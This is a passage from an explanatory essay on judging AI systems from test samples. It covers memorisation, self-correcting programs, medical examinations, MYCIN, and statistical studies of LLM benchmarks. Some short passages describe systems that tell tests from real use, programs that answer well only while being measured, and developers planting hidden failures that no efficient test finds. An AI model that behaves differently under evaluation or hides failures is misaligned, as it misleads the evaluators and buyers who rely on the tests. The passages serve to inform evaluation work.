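Shieber's formula assumes that the tester draws conversations uniformly and independently from all possible ones. If the developer can predict the questions, storing the answers is no longer a problem. Suppose a tax exam takes its questions from a bank of 10,000 past ones, and a good answer is 1,000 characters long. A developer can store answers to the whole bank in about 10 megabytes. Audits of real tests have found systems that memorised questions in this way.

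Only the person who chose the questions knows whether they were unpredictable. Shieber compares a transcript with a "cooked demo", in which a presenter keeps to topics that the program handles well. A reader of the transcript sees a machine that can apparently discuss anything. A buyer who wants the protection of random questions therefore has to choose them herself or trust whoever did.

She also needs to know that the system did the work itself. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other. Block has a similar example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. A tax company could similarly forward difficult questions to a human accountant in secret, and the test would then measure the accountant's competence.

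The argument also depends on a sound judge. Suppose a system replies sensibly in half of all conversations, and the judge notices only half of the bad ones. The judge will accept 75% of its conversations, right at the pass mark, so the system has roughly an even chance of passing, and a longer test won't help. Judges do make such mistakes. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions later competitions in which simple programs fooled a third or a half of the judges, though the trials were very small.

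### Narrow ability without memorising

Even with perfect questions and a perfect judge, Shieber's argument excludes only systems that store a separate reply for each conversation. Block suggested that a hybrid machine that combines a relatively small store of replies with a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as most people. A stock reply such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" can fit thousands of different remarks, so counting conversations doesn't show how much storage such a machine needs.

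*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) objects to this move, arguing that the look-up program must be exhaustive, with no appeal to a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That rule is reasonable for judging Block's thought experiment, but a developer who wants to pass a test has no reason to follow it. The tester still has to find the conversations in which the tricks fail, and the sampling results show how many questions that may take.

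A system can also have a real, compact ability that covers very little. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far too many to store, yet a small program can multiply any pair. It would pass an unpredictable multiplication test of any length and could do nothing else. Similarly, the children in Armstrong's story about the school inspector could answer new questions about eighteenth-century France without having memorised the answers.

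A test can show that a system has a general method for the kind of questions in the test without showing that the method works on other kinds. If a developer prepares an AI tax adviser for personal tax returns, testing it on a thousand new questions about personal returns can rule out memorising, but the buyer learns nothing about how well it handles company tax.

### Programs that correct themselves

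Another weakness of ordinary sampling is that a system can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong every time on the one case a client brings. For some mathematical tasks, *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) shows how to get the right answer on any particular input, with high probability, from a program that is right on most inputs.

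The method is easiest to follow for a linear function, meaning one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose a program P should multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the last two digits, and that all sums and differences also keep only their last two digits. P works on every input except 30, where the right answer is 10. A user who needs f(30) doesn't ask for it directly. She picks a random number r from 0 to 99 and calculates

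P(30 + r) − P(r).

If r is 58, she asks P for the answers at 88 and 58, gets 16 and 6, and subtracts to get 10. This fails only if one of her two questions is 30, which happens when r is 0 or 30. P is always wrong about 30, but she gets the right answer for 98 of the 100 values of r.

The same reasoning applies to any input x. Since r is random, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number in the range. If P errs on 1% of inputs, each of the two questions has a 1% chance of hitting an error, so a trial goes wrong at most 2% of the time. The user runs five trials with a new r each time and takes the majority answer. At least three trials must go wrong for the majority to be wrong, and the probability of that is at most

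10(0.02)³(0.98)² + 5(0.02)⁴(0.98) + (0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or less than one in 10,000. Asking for P(30) five times and taking a majority would achieve nothing, because P would give the same wrong answer each time. The improvement comes from replacing the hard question with random ones.

The user still needs to know that P is usually right, and she can check this without a list of correct answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes two tests. The linearity test picks two random inputs and checks whether P(x₁ + x₂) = P(x₁) + P(x₂). A program that multiplied by 8 would pass that test every time, so the neighbour test checks that raising the input by 1 raises the answer by 7, the correct amount here.

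For multiplication that keeps only a remainder, Warmbrand gives a version of the test that, with 95% probability in each case, passes a program with an error rate up to 1 in 864 and fails a program with an error rate of 1 in 16 or more. A program between those rates may pass or fail. Reaching that probability takes about 5,000 linearity checks and 140 neighbour checks.

Multiplying two ordinary numbers works in much the same way. The user splits each number into two random parts, asks for the four products of the parts and combines them, with a small correction if the parts add up to more than the allowed range. On their own, the 300 correct multiplications from the previous section support only an error rate below 1%. With this method, if the tester drew the numbers uniformly from the same range as the random parts, each trial of four products is wrong at most 4% of the time, and the majority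 answer from seven trials is wrong less than once in 12,000 times. These bounds hold for every pair of numbers in the range, including pairs on which the program always fails.

### Why tax advice is different

Random self-reducibility makes this possible. Roughly speaking, Feigenbaum and Fortnow's *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* defines a function as having this property if someone can quickly turn any question x into one or more random questions, and quickly work out the answer to x from the answers to those. The distribution of each random question may depend on the length of x but on nothing else about it. Such a function is, in a precise sense, as hard on average as it is in the worst case, so we can turn a program that does well on average into one that does well on every question.

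Professional work seldom has this property. Nobody knows how to turn the case of an emigrant with shares in three countries into the cases of several random clients whose tax bills add up to the emigrant's. Even simple tax calculations don't add up in this way. If the rate is 10% on the first $10,000 of income and 40% above that, a person who earns $20,000 owes $5,000, while two people who each earn $10,000 owe $2,000 in total. Advice on whether to incorporate a business isn't a number, and no formula combines two pieces of advice into a third.

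Many mathematical problems probably lack the property too. The NP-complete problems are a large family that includes many kinds of scheduling and route planning. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that these problems have no such reduction in which the user chooses all the random questions at once, unless a hierarchy of harder problem classes collapses to its third level. Most specialists think such a collapse is unlikely.

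A tester can still use part of the method on professional work by checking that related answers agree. For example, a couple's joint tax bill should not change when they list their names in the other order. Such checks can reveal errors without an answer key. But a system that applies the same wrong rule to both versions will pass, just as the program that multiplied by 8 passed the linearity test. Agreement between two answers also doesn't give the tester the right answer to a third question.

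### Programs that adapt to the questions

Self-correction also requires that P's answer to each question depend only on that question. Suppose P can remember earlier questions, and someone has designed it to add 1 to the first answer in each pair. All five trials for f(30) then give the same wrong answer, 11. The same program could have answered every question correctly while the user was estimating its error rate. A separate paper by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (1989), deals with programs that adapt to earlier questions.

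A tester can prevent this by sending each question to a fresh copy of the system with no memory of the other questions. A language model may give different answers to the same question, but that doesn't matter as long as nothing carries over between copies. For a linear function, fresh copies also remove any clue about whether a test is under way, because each question is a random number and looks the same in the test as in use.

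Tax questions make it easier for a system to tell a test from real work. An exam question with round figures and four possible answers looks quite different from a client's rambling email, even to a fresh copy of the system that has seen nothing else. A developer can therefore tune the system to do well on the exam while it remains poor at dealing with clients, and testing fresh copies won't reveal the difference.

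Goldwasser and co-authors showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can train a model with hidden failures that no efficient test will find.

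## Examinations of people and the first expert programs

Medical licensing boards face the same problem as the buyer of a tax adviser. A board examines a doctor on a few conditions and then certifies that the doctor can treat thousands. Researchers have found since the 1970s that performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on the next.

### Case specificity

In the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced doctors and students examine standardised patients, people trained to present the same illness in the same way each time. The Michigan State group asked the doctors and students to think aloud, while the McMaster group showed them a video of the meeting afterwards and asked what they had been thinking. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, recounts that experts and students worked in much the same way, thinking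 of several diagnoses within minutes and then gathering information to decide between them, but that the experts' early diagnoses were better.

Success on one problem was also a weak predictor of success on another, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Arthur Elstein, who wrote up the Michigan State research with Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka in 1978, called this content specificity. Examiners also call it case specificity. Suppose half of all doctors handle any given case well. With a correlation of 0.2, a doctor who handled the first case well has a 60% chance of handling the second well, compared with 40% for a doctor who handled the first badly.

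Vu and Barrows (1994), in *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments*, report the same variability even between cases from one specialty, and between patients with the same diagnosis but different complaints. They also cite similar results from tests of soldiers, writers and science pupils. These results suggest that it may be hard to find keystone questions, whose answers would indicate how a candidate does on many others.

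One explanation is that expertise consists largely of stored knowledge. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, in *General overview of the theories used in assessment*, describe Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess players. Grandmasters could reproduce a position far more accurately than good amateurs after seeing it for a few seconds, because they already knew so many positions, but they did not think further ahead. If doctors also rely on knowledge of particular diseases, a doctor can be an expert on one disease and nearly a layman on another.

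### How many cases an examiner needs

Examiners measure how reproducible scores are with a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. They often treat 0.8 as the minimum. To see how it grows with the number of cases, suppose that a candidate's score on a case is the sum of a general ability and a part peculiar to that case. If ability accounts for a share r of the variance between candidates on one case, the peculiar part accounts for 1 − r. Averaging k cases leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k, so the reliability of the average is

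r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, and r is also the correlation between two cases. If r is 0.1, 36 cases give 3.6/4.5, or 0.8. At the top of Norman's range, where r is 0.3, ten cases are enough to reach 0.8.

The Spearman-Brown formula fits real examinations fairly well. In Australia and New Zealand, candidates for the intensive-care specialty take two clinical cases in front of two examiners. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* reports a reliability of 0.42 for this examination and calculates that candidates would have to take 11 cases to exceed 0.8. By the formula, 0.42 for two cases implies 0.27 for one, and 11 such cases reach 0.80. Adding examiners would help much less, since differences between them accounted for only 3.5% of the variance in scores. But the examiners could discuss a candidate before settling their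 marks, which may have made them agree more.

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, collected reliability estimates for different kinds of examination. These are some of them, by total testing time:

| Format | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short written cases | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Long simulated cases, worked through in full | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
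| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Series of short stations with simulated patients | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Short oral examinations after watching the candidate with a real patient | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Each row comes from a single study with its own design, so the ranking means little. But every format needed hours of testing, and the oral examination did almost as well as the stations. This was surprising because medical schools had introduced the stations to replace subjective oral examinations with an objective, standardised test. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that the stations were reliable mainly because each candidate met more cases, patients and examiners.

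Examiners can fit in even more cases by shortening each one. *Script Concordance Tests* reports reliability above 0.75 from one hour of written testing with 20 cases and 60 questions. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against taking this too far. One older format, which split solving a patient's problem into isolated steps, was poor at telling experts from beginners. Similarly, examiners' overall ratings reflected expertise better than detailed checklists did. When sub-tasks are not separable, shortening them can therefore make a score more reproducible while measuring less of what a doctor does.

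### Where the differences in scores come from

The Spearman-Brown formula treats everything except general ability as one kind of error. Generalizability theory separates the error by source, so an examiner can see whether to add tasks, raters or something else. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, explains it with a Californian science test from 1989–1990. Pupils did five practical tasks, such as identifying rocks and working out why fish in a lake were dying, and three raters marked every answer from 0 to 4.

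Differences between the pupils' general levels made up 29% of the total variance in marks. The largest part, 48%, arose because different pupils did well on different tasks, one with rocks and another with fish. Another 9% came from some tasks being harder than others, and less than 1% from some raters being stricter than others. The remaining 14% or so was mostly unexplained.

An examiner can use these figures to predict the reliability of a test that nobody has given yet. Five tasks with three raters, or 15 marks for each pupil, had a reliability of 0.73. Ten tasks with one rater would need only ten marks for each pupil and would reach 0.82. Brennan finds the same large variation across tasks in almost all published tests of this type. However, raters agree this well only when they have training and clear marking rules. Early twentieth-century studies found that teachers gave the same school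 essay widely different grades.

Later research has questioned whether the case is the right unit to sample. In *How specific is case specificity?* (2006), Norman, Bordage and colleagues analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, most with several questions. About 80% of the error variance lay between questions within the same case, whereas students who knew some cases and not others should have tended to get the questions within a case all right or all wrong. Two or three questions per case gave the best reliability for a fixed testing time. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* reports a similar pattern in Korea, where differences between cases made up at most about 2% of the variance.

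Some of this variation may be measurement error. Kreiter raises this possibility in *Case Specificity*, arguing that measures of clinical skill are imprecise and that psychologists have built theories of clinical reasoning on the resulting error. A doctor who misreads a question gets the same mark as one who has never heard of the disease. Examiners can't easily tell the two apart by repeating the case, because the doctor will remember it.

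Unlike an examiner of people, a tester can give one inheritance-tax case to 20 fresh copies of an AI tax adviser. If ten fail, chance plays a large part in each answer. If all 20 fail while the system handles similar cases well, it has a specific gap.

### The sociologist and the physicists

A test with many questions may still cover only one kind of work. In 1972 the sociologist Harry Collins began studying physicists who look for gravitational waves, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) says that he could discuss their subject competently over lunch but could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He calls the ability to discuss a subject interactional expertise and the ability to do the work contributory expertise. Peer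 reviewers and managers of technical projects often rely on interactional expertise.

To test the idea, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist, and both answered them. Nine other physicists from the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. *Nature* reported this in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects to any suggestion of a hoax, because he thinks his answers showed real understanding.

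All nine judges assessed the same seven answers by the same man, so having more judges did not enlarge the sample of questions. Even if the questions had been chosen at random and he had answered all seven well, he could still have been unable to answer up to about 35% of such questions.

Collins ran a more careful version in 2015, when he thought his expertise had faded. This time there were eight new questions and nine people answered them, including astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. The markers saw the 72 answers in random order and gave each one to four points, so the maximum was 32. The average totals were:

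| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The comparison groups make this much better evidence than the first game, because they show that the questions were hard enough to expose scientists from a neighbouring field and that Collins still came close to the specialists. The results also depend heavily on the grader, since the social scientists in the last column could hardly tell anyone apart. Collins himself wrongly marked down the physicists' answers about why a detector should go underground, because he was relying on an explanation that had been standard ten years earlier.

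In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) found that judges could pick out people who were not well versed in a group's language, but could not distinguish people who were well versed in it from people who also shared the group's practice. In one experiment, blind people pretended to be sighted much more successfully than sighted people pretended to be blind. Blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, but few sighted people have the same exposure to blind people's talk.

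All of Collins's questions asked for explanations. One request for a calculation would have given him away, so the test supports the claim that he understood gravitational-wave physics but not that he could do it. People who can explain physics can usually also do the calculations, because physicists learn both in the same years of training. An AI system may have learned the two skills separately, and its weakness may be the opposite of Collins's. A tax program, for example, might calculate every figure correctly but be hopeless at explaining them to a client, so the tester has to set both kinds of task.

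### MYCIN and ten cases of meningitis

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN, a program for choosing antibiotics. It used rules based on specialists' judgement, first for blood infections and later also for meningitis, an infection around the brain. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared it with doctors in one of the first blinded tests of an expert program. Their earlier unblinded evaluation, on blood infections, was hard to interpret because the judges disagreed about the best treatment and might have been biased.

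A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with at most three viral cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, put the ten prescriptions for each case into a standard format and a random order, and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere who had published on meningitis. These specialists did not know that one prescriber was a program.

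The evaluators accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions (52 of 80 ratings). The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them got 62.5%. The resident got 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN, three of the specialists and the patients' own doctors covered every treatable organism, though the patients' doctors often did so by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once. The student failed to cover a treatable organism in three cases.

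The evaluators disagreed so much that nobody could have scored near 100%, so MYCIN's 65% was a better result than it would look without the human scores. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the evaluators had done, but the other four rated it unacceptable because they would have added a second drug. The same evaluators also graded work by specialists and by a student, without knowing whose it was, and those grades provided a basis for judging MYCIN's score.

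The ranking is less secure, because MYCIN was only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best specialist, and those ratings covered ten patients. Yu and colleagues report a significant difference among the ten prescribers overall, but the student accounts for about half of the variation between their scores. The test's degrees of freedom (9 and 70) also match a comparison of 80 totals, one from each evaluator for each prescriber. Such a comparison accounts for variation from the choice of evaluators but not from the choice of cases. With correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between scores on different cases, a ten-case examination would have a reliability of 0.53 to 0.81 even for ranking doctors.

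Ten cases provide even less evidence about rare mistakes. If they had been a random sample, finding no missed organism in ten cases would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. Most evaluators accepted MYCIN's treatment in seven of the ten cases, which would be compatible with majority acceptance in about 35% to 93% of all cases. But the sample was not random, because Yu and colleagues wanted hard and varied cases. A run of ordinary admissions might not have fully tested the program or the doctors. They acknowledged that the evaluators' time had limited them to a small number of cases, and mentioned further tests on several hundred.

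The evaluation gives good evidence that MYCIN could choose drugs for difficult meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists, given a summary someone else had written. It did not test whether the program could decide what belonged in the summary or treat any other disease. A human specialist who prescribed as well as MYCIN could almost certainly examine a patient too, but only because people have to learn how to do so to become specialists.

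### What depends on the candidates being people

The advice to use many different tasks applies to AI systems as well as doctors, but the figure of 36 cases doesn't. Reliability describes how well an examination separates the members of a group. If every doctor in a group handled exactly 95% of cases well, an examination of any length would have a reliability of zero, even though a long one would measure each doctor accurately. Brennan notes that, for this reason, an examiner who cares about individual scores may prefer to use the margin of error of those scores.

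Someone who wants to know how good a single system is, such as the buyer of one tax adviser, should calculate the number of questions from the margin of error she can accept, as in ordinary sampling theory. Suppose again that candidates handle half of all cases well on average and that the correlation between cases is 0.1. A 36-case examination then has a reliability of 0.8, but a typical candidate's score still has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

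Examinations also rely on what candidates have in common. Roschelle, in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, explains that test makers try out questions on people and keep only those that separate stronger from weaker candidates. A question that every law student can answer doesn't help rank law students, so test makers drop it, and an AI system that would get it wrong is never tested on it. Test makers also check a new examination by comparing people's scores with other measures of their ability. Roschelle points out that neither step guarantees anything about a machine.

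People's strengths and weaknesses follow their training. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten give the example of medical students, who do well on heart questions just after a cardiology placement and better on bones and joints just after orthopaedics. An examiner who knows the curriculum can guess where the gaps will be and sample accordingly. Examiners can't assume that an AI system's gaps follow a curriculum, and finding out how its abilities cluster requires scores from many systems on many tests.

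## Statistical studies across many models and tests

If performance on some tasks reliably predicts performance on others, a tester can set a few tasks and skip the rest. Doctors' performance on one case only weakly predicts their performance on the next. Researchers have far more data for studying this in AI models, because public leaderboards give the scores of thousands of models on the same tests.

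### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why the scores rise and fall together. In the simplest version there is one factor, and a model's score on test i, on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, is

score = Lᵢ f + e.

Here f is the model's level of the factor, Lᵢ is the test's loading, and e is whatever is specific to that model on that test. The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. With several factors, arithmetic tests might depend on one and legal tests on another, in which case a good arithmetic score would be weak evidence of legal ability.

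*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that models once did poorly on, such as logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. The average correlation between scores on different groups was 0.64, which is what a single factor with a loading of 0.8 on every group would produce. Two groups that involve recalling facts from a list had a correlation of 0.93. The lowest correlation was 0.11, between questions about sport and puzzles about liars.

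Earlier researchers had disagreed about the number of factors. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models in 2023 and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. A year later Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in scores.

A correlation of 0.64 is high by the standards of psychology, but it is of little use to a buyer because a model's score on one group explains only about 41% of the variance in its score on another. Correlations also describe how models rank rather than how well they do, so two tests can correlate perfectly even if every model scores 50 points lower on the second.

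### Size and ability

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly measured model size. Larger models, which have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), do better on nearly everything. In the standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tests shared, and model size predicted 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor stands in for size, and that a better analysis would treat size as an influence on several separate abilities.

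The data only partly support this. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So models that do well for their size on one group of questions also tend to do so on others. Better training data or methods could explain that.

Kearns also tested whether abilities estimated from 18 of the groups could predict scores on the nineteenth. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on that group to estimate how they depended on those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method by Ruan and colleagues that also uses scores on other tests and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone.

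Scores on other tests were therefore much more informative than size. Kearns's improvement on the older method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single group of questions about the order of events in time. The prediction error also varied widely, from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 4.8 for the puzzles about liars and 5.9 for the questions about time. A tester who had skipped those last two groups would have guessed their scores badly, even from other scores on the same benchmark.

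### Item response theory and shorter tests

Factor analysis usually works with total scores, while item response theory works with single questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The number c is the chance of guessing right, such as 0.25 with four options, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time. A model two units stronger is correct 91% of the time, and one two units weaker 34% of the time.

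In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used this theory to shorten tests. They fitted the curves to the answers of several hundred earlier models and chose about 100 questions that represented the rest. A new model answers those 100 questions, its ability is estimated from the answers, and the curves give its chance of getting each remaining question right. On MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, the estimated score was within about 2 percentage points of the full score on average. For a model that scores 70%, the average error with 100 randomly chosen questions would be nearly 4 points, and it would take roughly three times as many random questions to match the accuracy of the chosen ones.

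This is a real saving for a developer who tests a new version every week. But it predicts the MMLU score from MMLU questions, so it supports generalisation only to similar questions. It also assumes that the same questions will be hard for a new model as for earlier ones. *Scales++* (2025) proposes choosing the subset by rating what each question requires.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed those ratings in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026. They wrote 18 scales for what a question can require, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding of other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question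 is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might require level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on every scale. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 would therefore fail about half the tasks at level 4, and a firm that needs its tax advice to be right 95% of the time would have to limit the model to less demanding questions.

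For each model they also trained a predictor, which takes a question's ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model will succeed. They measured how well it separated successes from failures with a number called AUROC. If someone picks one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher probability. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

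| Questions to predict | Predictor using demand ratings | Llama model trained on the questions' text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | much lower |

The ratings help most on unfamiliar material, which is where the tester needs them. They are also easy to interpret, since they can show that a model probably failed because a question demanded more logical reasoning than it had. But an AUROC of 0.75 still means that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. Microsoft's announcement of the work, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which fell to 0.85 on new ones. AUROC is also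 not the share of correct predictions. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the questions right, so someone who always predicted success would have been correct 84% of the time without knowing anything about the questions.

On new benchmarks, the predictions worsened most for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering and are the models a buyer would have wanted. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and to the many combinations of demands missing from their 20 benchmarks. They expect wider coverage to restore the accuracy, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis. They also had only about 300 questions that tested social understanding, and few tasks that required a model to act and respond to events.

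In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues tested a predictor that used only three ratings of each question: how unusual it was, how much work it involved, and how hard the answer was to guess. The predictor had no information about the reasoning or knowledge required, yet it reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Much of a model's success on these tests therefore depends on features that have little to do with the ability named in a benchmark's title.

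The ratings also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding. A claim that a system "can reason" is therefore incomplete without the level of reasoning involved.

### What a correlation says about one system

The main objection to all these correlations is that they describe a population of models rather than individual models. Most developers use similar designs, train on much of the same internet text and try to improve everything at once, so a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. A developer who trains a model specifically for one test breaks this connection, as the principal did in Armstrong's story about the school inspector. Adding that model to a table of 4,395 others would hardly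 change the correlations, but a prediction based on them could be very wrong for that model.

Correlations can also weaken without any tuning when a buyer compares models of similar quality. For example, if general ability contributes 0.64 to the variance of scores on each test and test-specific factors contribute 0.36, two tests have a correlation of 0.64. Among only the best models, the part due to general ability might fall to 0.09 while the other part stays the same, which would lower the correlation to 0.09/0.45, or 0.2. Kearns's models ranged from under one billion parameters to more than 140 billion, while a firm choosing between three leading products compares a much narrower range.

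Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the mix of models changes quickly. The leaderboard that supplied the data closed in March 2025, and its creators said its tests had become obsolete because they didn't assess newer skills in reasoning and acting as agents. Many of its entries were closely related. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from an earlier version of the leaderboard and kept only 591, mainly to remove near-duplicates.

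Zhou and colleagues make the same criticism of factor analysis. They think Burnell's group and Ilić and Gignac probably reached different conclusions because the two studies sampled different models. They argue that their own method avoids this problem because a model's ability profile comes entirely from its own answers to thousands of rated questions, so adding or removing other models can't change it.

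That is a good answer to the problem of populations, but it doesn't address tuning. If a developer had trained a model on the 20 public benchmarks, the model would succeed at high levels of demand and its profile would show high abilities. Rating how unusual each question is was meant to help, because models are more likely to have seen common questions in training. But a question's rating is the same for every model, so it can't show whether a particular model was trained on the benchmarks. A direct check would be to tune a model to half of the benchmarks and see how badly its profile predicted its results on the other half.

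### A network of tested relations

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that no single test can show that a model has an ability such as reasoning. The idea goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who proposed in 1955 that an abstract quality gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a set of laws relating it to other qualities and to observable results.

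A designer of a reasoning benchmark who followed this advice would start with the network. She would list the narrow tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a number sequence or drawing a conclusion from premises, and the other abilities that should or should not correlate with it. She would then build tests for each task and check that two independent tests of the same task agree. She would combine the results into a reasoning score only after that check, and then see whether the score correlated with the other abilities as expected. For example, it might be expected to rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

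The requirement that some correlations be low is easy to overlook. In Kearns's example, if scores on one mathematics benchmark predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on a geography quiz, the results are not evidence of mathematical ability in particular. This requirement is hard to meet because scores on nearly all tests of language models are highly correlated.

When the results don't fit the network, the designer has to decide whether the test or the theory is wrong, and Freiesleben admits that no rule settles this. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. Another objection comes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores, and that correlations can't establish this, however strong they are. Freiesleben replies that if such causes exist, they will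 produce systematic correlations. If they don't exist, he argues, a network that fits the data still gives people some justification for using words like "reasoning" about a model.

The network also has to link the score to the job. Freiesleben mentions the example of reasoning scores being strongly correlated with skill at filling in tax forms. The population objection applies to this link too, because a correlation across last year's models supports the inference for a new product only if its developer made it in much the same way as those models.

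### What published benchmarks sample

Few benchmarks come with a network of this kind. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, found by searching 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and recorded how each paper defined the ability its benchmark was meant to measure. They found a definition in 78.2% of cases, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a definition that most researchers would accept.

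The reviewers judged that 61.2% of the abilities were made up of smaller ones. An "agent" benchmark, for instance, may require a model to recognise what a user wants and produce output in a fixed format. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately, because a single score doesn't show which part failed.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. Designers wrote new questions for 43.3% of the benchmarks, took questions from existing benchmarks for 42.6% and had language models generate them for 31.2%, often combining these methods. Reusing questions carries over the gaps in the earlier sample and makes it more likely that models have already seen the questions.

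Scoring narrows the sample further. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% based at least some of the score on an exact match with a stored answer, while only 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching rules out open-ended work such as business advice.

About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to; 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review covered only conference papers up to 2024, not companies' private tests.

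### GPQA and "graduate-level reasoning"

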